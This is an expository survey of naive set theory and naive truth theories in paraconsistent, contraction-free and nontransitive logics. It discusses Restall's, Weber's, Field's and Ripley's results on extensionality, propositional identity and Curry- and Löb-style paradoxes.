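In LP, Graham Priest's "logic of paradox", a sentence can be true, false or both, and "if A then B" means "not A, or B". Modus ponens fails when A is both true and false and B is only false, because A and "if A then B" are then both true but B is not. A theory in LP can therefore contain every sentence of the form "a ∈ {x : φ(x)} if and only if φ(a)", but we cannot always infer one side from the other. If H ∈ H is both true and false, for example, the biconditional that links it to E is true even if E is only false, so the derivation cannot replace one with the other.

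Restall's *A Note on Naïve Set Theory in LP* (1992) gave a simple technique for constructing models of such theories, including models in which some standard axioms of set theory fail. These theories include the desired principles about sets but permit few conclusions from them. Buonaguidi and Nicolai note that they cannot even prove that a subset of a subset of x is a subset of x.

*Naive Set Theory with Extensionality in Partial Logic and in Paradoxical Logic* (Hinnion 1994) presented logics with truth-value gaps, and logics with contradictions, in which comprehension and extensionality do not lead to absurdity. One objection to several theories of this kind is that their language lacks identity, so no definition can contain it. Libert's paper on the paraconsistent logic Pac showed how to restore identity. Libert (2005) then proved that identity in definitions, together with extensionality,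 forces the use of non-monotonic operators. This makes models harder to construct, because the usual method proceeds in stages and requires that later stages never overturn the results of earlier ones. *Topological Models for Extensional Partial Set Theory* (Hinnion and Libert 2008) gave two partial results on whether an extensional theory is consistent in logics with gaps.

In *Notes on Inconsistent Set Theory*, Weber (2013) wants a theory in which one can do mathematics, and therefore uses a conditional that obeys modus ponens. Curry's paradox then rules out contraction, and contraposition rules out weakening. If the theory proves A, weakening gives ¬B → A, and contraposition gives ¬A → B. If the theory also proves ¬A, then B follows, whatever B is. Within these limits, Weber derives Zermelo's axioms, a theory of ordinal numbers and a principle for definitions by transfinite recursion.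 The theory also proves that Russell's set is not identical to itself, since it both has and lacks itself as a member.

Field and colleagues argue that no theory of this sort can be properly extensional if it proves some contradiction and has modus ponens and an ordinary negation. They first show that extensionality requires a conditional that contraposes. Otherwise A and B could be equivalent while ¬A and ¬B were not, and {y : A} and {y : B} would have the same members but belong to different sets. Now suppose the theory proves both B and ¬B. If it also proved ⊤ → B, contraposition would give ¬B → ⊥, and modus ponens would then give ⊥. So it cannot prove ⊤ → B. But since it proves B, everything belongs to both {x : B} and {x : ⊤}. The theory therefore has two universal classes that it cannot identify with each other, and replacing abstraction with comprehension would not help.

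Weber's paper appeared before this argument but accepts the same kind of consequence. It discusses a set 𝒵 to which x belongs exactly when x does not belong to it. By excluded middle, everything both is and is not a member of 𝒵, so 𝒵 is in a sense both universal and empty. Weber's theory identifies 𝒵 with neither the universal set nor the empty set, which he calls good news, since the alternative is triviality. Weber and Field and colleagues disagree about what "the same members" means. Weber requires x ∈ a and x ∈ b to entail each other, which they do not when a is 𝒵 and b is the universal set. Field and colleagues expect any two classes that contain everything to count as having the same members. Weber's reading is coherent, but it makes the identity of sets depend on how their definitions are related, which is close to what distinguishes properties from sets.

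### Cut

David Ripley keeps both naive principles and full classical logic but gives up cut. On Restall's reading of sequents, the last step of the derivation from H means that if it is a mistake to deny p while asserting H ∈ H, and also a mistake to deny p while denying H ∈ H, then it is a mistake to deny p at all. Someone who rejects cut can answer that the mistake is taking any stand on H ∈ H. *Précis of Uncut* (2021), a summary of Ripley's book on the paradoxes, maintains that every paradoxical argument uses cut and that nothing justifies cut.

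*Naive Set Theory and Nontransitive Logic* (2015) applies the approach to sets. The approach is the only option here that keeps abstraction, extensionality and classical logic together. But without cut, proving a lemma and then proving a theorem from it does not guarantee that the theorem can be proved without assuming the lemma.

Let r be Russell's set and let w = {x : r ∈ r}. According to Buonaguidi and Nicolai, Ripley's theory proves that w is identical to the empty set, that w has a member, and that the empty set has none. In classical mathematics, these three results would together yield a contradiction about the empty set, from which every other sentence would follow. In Ripley's theory each result is provable, but one cannot in general combine them to draw the further conclusion.

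## The same argument for truth, propositions and reasoning about one's own beliefs

A naive theory of truth has no sets, but it has rules that correspond to abstraction. For every sentence, such as "snow is white", they let us infer "it is true that snow is white", and vice versa. The counterpart of extensionality is a rule about when two sentences have the same truth value or express the same proposition. Restall derives triviality from each version of this rule.

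### Truth values

Let |A| be the truth value of the sentence A, and let T stand for "is true", so that T|A| and A entail each other. Under Restall's identity rule, one can deny |A| = |B| only if one is prepared to assert one of the two sentences and deny the other. Now let L name the truth value of the sentence |TL| = |p|. Formal theories have standard devices for such self-reference, and English has the phrase "this sentence". If p is "all numbers are prime", TL amounts to

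This sentence has the same truth value as "all numbers are prime".

If this sentence, S, is true, it has the same truth value as p, so all numbers are prime. Hence S entails p, and anyone who denies p must also deny S. But S is the claim that S and p have the same truth value, and they can deny that only by asserting one of the two and denying the other. Since they deny both, they cannot deny S. It is therefore a mistake to deny p, whatever p is.

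Restall concludes from the same rule that there are at most two truth values, because of any three, two are equal. Denying |A| = |B|, |B| = |C| and |C| = |A| together would require asserting one sentence in each pair and denying the other. This is impossible with three sentences, because at least two of them must both be asserted or both be denied.

Anyone who recognises a third status besides truth and falsity can therefore easily reject the rule. People who believe in truth-value gaps think the Liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", is neither true nor false. They deny both the Liar and "0 = 1", but they accept the negation of "0 = 1" and not that of the Liar, so they have a reason to assign the two sentences different truth values. People who believe that some sentences are both true and false can give a similar reply. Restall accepts that the rule is a strong commitment for either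 group.

### Propositions

The corresponding rule for propositions is harder to avoid. Let ⟨A⟩ be the proposition that A, so that T⟨A⟩ and A entail each other. Restall's second rule identifies ⟨A⟩ with ⟨B⟩ when A and B provably entail each other. Like the rule form of extensionality, this rule does not apply under further assumptions.

Let P name the proposition that ⟨TP⟩ = ⟨⊥⟩, that is, that "P is true" expresses the same proposition as an absurdity. Write S for TP and E for the identity ⟨S⟩ = ⟨⊥⟩. The truth rules let us exchange S and E.

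1. S ⊢ T⟨S⟩, by the truth rules.
2. T⟨S⟩, E ⊢ T⟨⊥⟩, by substitution.
3. S, E ⊢ ⊥, from 1 and 2 by cut and the truth rules.
4. S ⊢ ⊥, from 3 by putting S for E and counting the two copies of S as one.
5. ⊥ ⊢ S, because ⊥ entails everything.
6. ⊢ E, from 4 and 5 by the identity rule.
7. ⊢ S, from 6 by the truth rules.
8. ⊢ ⊥, from 4 and 7 by cut.

Line 4 uses contraction, as the derivation for classes does. Whether a logic without contraction avoids triviality depends on how much substitution it allows. Line 2 needs only the principle that if one of two identical propositions is true, so is the other. If we require only this of identity, we can read ⟨A⟩ = ⟨B⟩ as "⟨A⟩ is true if and only if ⟨B⟩ is true". The identity rule and line 2 both hold on this reading, and S becomes equivalent to "S if and only if ⊥", a close relative of Curry's sentence. Nicolai and colleagues prove that naive truth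 is consistent in affine logic, even when sentences can contain their own names. Line 4 therefore fails there, and the theory is not trivial.

But identical propositions should share every property, not only their truth. If substitution applies to every condition, including those built from ⊗ and the identity sign, then identities between propositions contract, just as identities between sets do. Since S is equivalent to the identity E, this restores line 4, and the rest of the proof works without a general rule of contraction.

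Truth theorists could reject full substitution, an option that Grišin's set theory lacks. In Grišin's theory, full substitution follows from abstraction, which turns conditions into objects. The truth rules do not do this, so full substitution is a separate principle. Without it, two "identical" propositions might differ in some respect, so "=" would express a kind of equivalence rather than identity.

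### How finely to distinguish propositions

Many philosophers identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds where it is true. Restall argues that this view commits them to the identity rule. In the usual models of non-classical logics, if A does not entail B, there is a world (or some other point in the model) where A holds and B does not. So if A and B entail each other, they hold at the same worlds and determine the same set.

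Believers in gaps have a good reply. In many of their logics the Liar entails ⊥, because it entails its own negation and a contradiction entails everything. Since ⊥ also entails the Liar, Restall's rule identifies the two propositions. But ⊥ is not true, so by full substitution the Liar is not true either. The Liar is the proposition that it is not true, so we have proved the Liar, and hence ⊥. So believers in gaps who use these logics cannot accept both the rule and full substitution, even without P. They should also distinguish propositions that are true at the same worlds but false at different ones.

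Field (2026) shows in *Propositions, Properties, and Paradox* that even this distinction is not fine enough. Suppose each proposition has value 1, ½ (neither true nor false) or 0 at each world, and propositions are identical exactly when they have the same value at every world. Field's k₁, in effect Restall's P, is the proposition that "k₁ is true" expresses the same proposition as ⊥.

- If k₁ has value 1 at some world, it differs from ⊥ there. The identity is then false, so k₁ should have value 0.
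- If k₁ has value 0 at every world, it agrees with ⊥ everywhere. The identity is then true, so k₁ should have value 1.
- k₁ cannot have value ½ anywhere, because this criterion makes every identity simply true or false.

A natural repair is to give an identity value ½ when one proposition has value ½ and the other has 0 or 1. Then k₁ can have value ½ everywhere. But the repair fails for k₂, the proposition that "k₂ is true" expresses the same proposition as the Liar, which has value ½ at every world. If k₂ also has value ½ at every world, it agrees with the Liar everywhere, so it should have value 1. If k₂ has value 1 at some world, it differs from the Liar there, so it should not have value 1. And k₂ cannot have value 0, because under the repaired criterion an identity is false only if one proposition has value 1 and the other 0 at the same world.

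Field instead keeps identity two-valued and denies that propositions with the same value at every world are always identical. The theory retains both naive truth and full substitution. To show that it is consistent, Field starts by treating all propositions as identical, calculates their values with a method due to Saul Kripke, uses those values to revise which propositions are identical, and repeats the process. The status of k₁ never settles, because whenever k₁ counts as identical to ⊥, it is true, so it counts as distinct at the next stage. It is then false, so it counts as identical again at the stage after that. Field identifies two propositions only if they are identical in every assignment of identities that keeps recurring, so k₁ is distinct from ⊥ even though both are false at every world. Propositions whose definitions do not mention identity are still identical exactly when they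 have the same value at every world.

In *What are we to accept, and what are we to reject*, a response to a book by Field, Restall (2009) had already argued that such fine distinctions do not remove the problem. The argument is about properties. However finely we distinguish them, Restall suggests, we can bundle the logically equivalent ones together and call each bundle a coarse property. Being water and being H₂O stay in different bundles, because logic alone does not connect them, so the bundles are not implausibly coarse. Yet the paradox still arises for them. Anyone who rejects the identity rule must therefore explain why this apparently harmless construction fails.

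Field's calculation for k₁ suggests an explanation. To form the bundles, we must know which properties are equivalent. But once the language can define properties using identities between bundles, some equivalences depend on how we form the bundles, and in cases like k₁ no way of forming them is stable. We can bundle the properties of the original language, but not all those of the enlarged language. This means that the language has no notion of "the same up to logical equivalence" that applies to everything definable in it.

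One could also deny that P exists by extending Kripke's view that Liar sentences express no proposition. Field objects by describing a man in Room 202 who thinks he is in Room 201. The man can surely believe that what the person in Room 202 is now saying isn't true, even if he is the one saying it. If propositions are what people believe, his sentence appears to express one.

Field also constructs such propositions without using sentences. Let F be any property of propositions. Let G be the property that a property q has when the proposition that q has q is an F. Then the proposition that G has G is true exactly when that proposition is an F. For a suitable F, this proposition is k₁. A theory with naive properties therefore cannot exclude k₁ just by restricting which sentences express propositions.

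### Reasoning about one's own beliefs

Reasoning about what one knows or can prove can also lead to paradox. Suppose that whatever is knowable is true, and that whatever we can prove is knowable. These assumptions are weaker than the naive truth rules, because they allow some truths to be unknowable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that they still produce a version of Curry's paradox, related to the "paradox of the Knower" that David Kaplan and Richard Montague, and separately John Myhill, published in 1960. This version uses a sentence γ, which is "if γ is knowable, then all numbers are prime".

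1. Assume that γ is knowable.
2. Then γ is true, so if γ is knowable, all numbers are prime.
3. So all numbers are prime, from 1 and 2.
4. So, without the assumption, if γ is knowable, all numbers are prime. This is γ itself.
5. We have now proved γ, so γ is knowable.
6. So all numbers are prime, from 4 and 5.

As with Curry's set, a contraction-free logic blocks line 3. It also blocks that line for a sentence χ that states that an absurdity follows from χ. This sentence is especially awkward for logicians who keep contraction and reject line 4, because they would have to derive an absurdity from χ and then decline to assert that it follows from χ.

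Provability in ordinary mathematics avoids the paradox because a mathematical theory generally cannot prove that whatever it proves is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a suitable theory of arithmetic proves "if A is provable, then A", it proves A. So a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove "if ⊥ is provable, then ⊥". Löb's proof uses a sentence much like γ. Leon Henkin, who refereed Löb's paper, noticed that the same method yields Curry's paradox for truth in ordinary language.

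Giving up contraction does not always avoid Löb's result. Nicolai and colleagues add an operator □, read as "I believe that", to their contraction-free theory of truth. The rules for □ let the reasoner believe whatever it proves. They also include a principle suited to a reasoner who is aware of its own beliefs: if A follows from B together with □B, then □A follows from □B alone. Suppose the reasoner also trusts its belief in some sentence A, so that □A ⊢ A. Let C be the sentence "if I believe that C is true, then A", and write TC for "C is true".

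1. TC, □TC ⊢ A, by the truth rules and modus ponens.
2. □TC ⊢ □A, by the principle about beliefs.
3. □TC ⊢ A, because the reasoner trusts its belief in A.
4. ⊢ TC, because line 3 proves C.
5. ⊢ □TC, because the reasoner believes what it has proved.
6. ⊢ A, from 3 and 5 by cut.

Trusting a belief in A therefore leads to a proof of A. If the reasoner trusts all its possible beliefs, it can prove every sentence. Without that trust the theory is consistent, since we can interpret every statement of the form □A as trivially true. The principle about beliefs partly replaces contraction, because line 1 needs both TC and □TC while line 2 needs only □TC. A defender of contraction-free logic could reject the principle for this reason, but would then have a weaker account of how a reasoner draws conclusions from its own beliefs.

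Neither Restall nor Field applies the paradox about P to agents, but its conditions are easy to restate for a reasoner. Suppose that a reasoner can form P, has ⊗ in its language, accepts the naive truth rules and cut, identifies propositions whenever it can prove them equivalent, and substitutes identical propositions in every context. Whether or not it trusts its beliefs, it can then prove every sentence, even in a contraction-free logic.

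For a theory of belief, the most natural condition to drop is that equivalent propositions are identical. All theorems of classical logic are provably equivalent in that logic, so under this condition anyone who believed one of them would, by substitution, believe them all. But people often accept a simple theorem while doubting a complicated one, which is a reason, independent of the paradox, to distinguish the two propositions.
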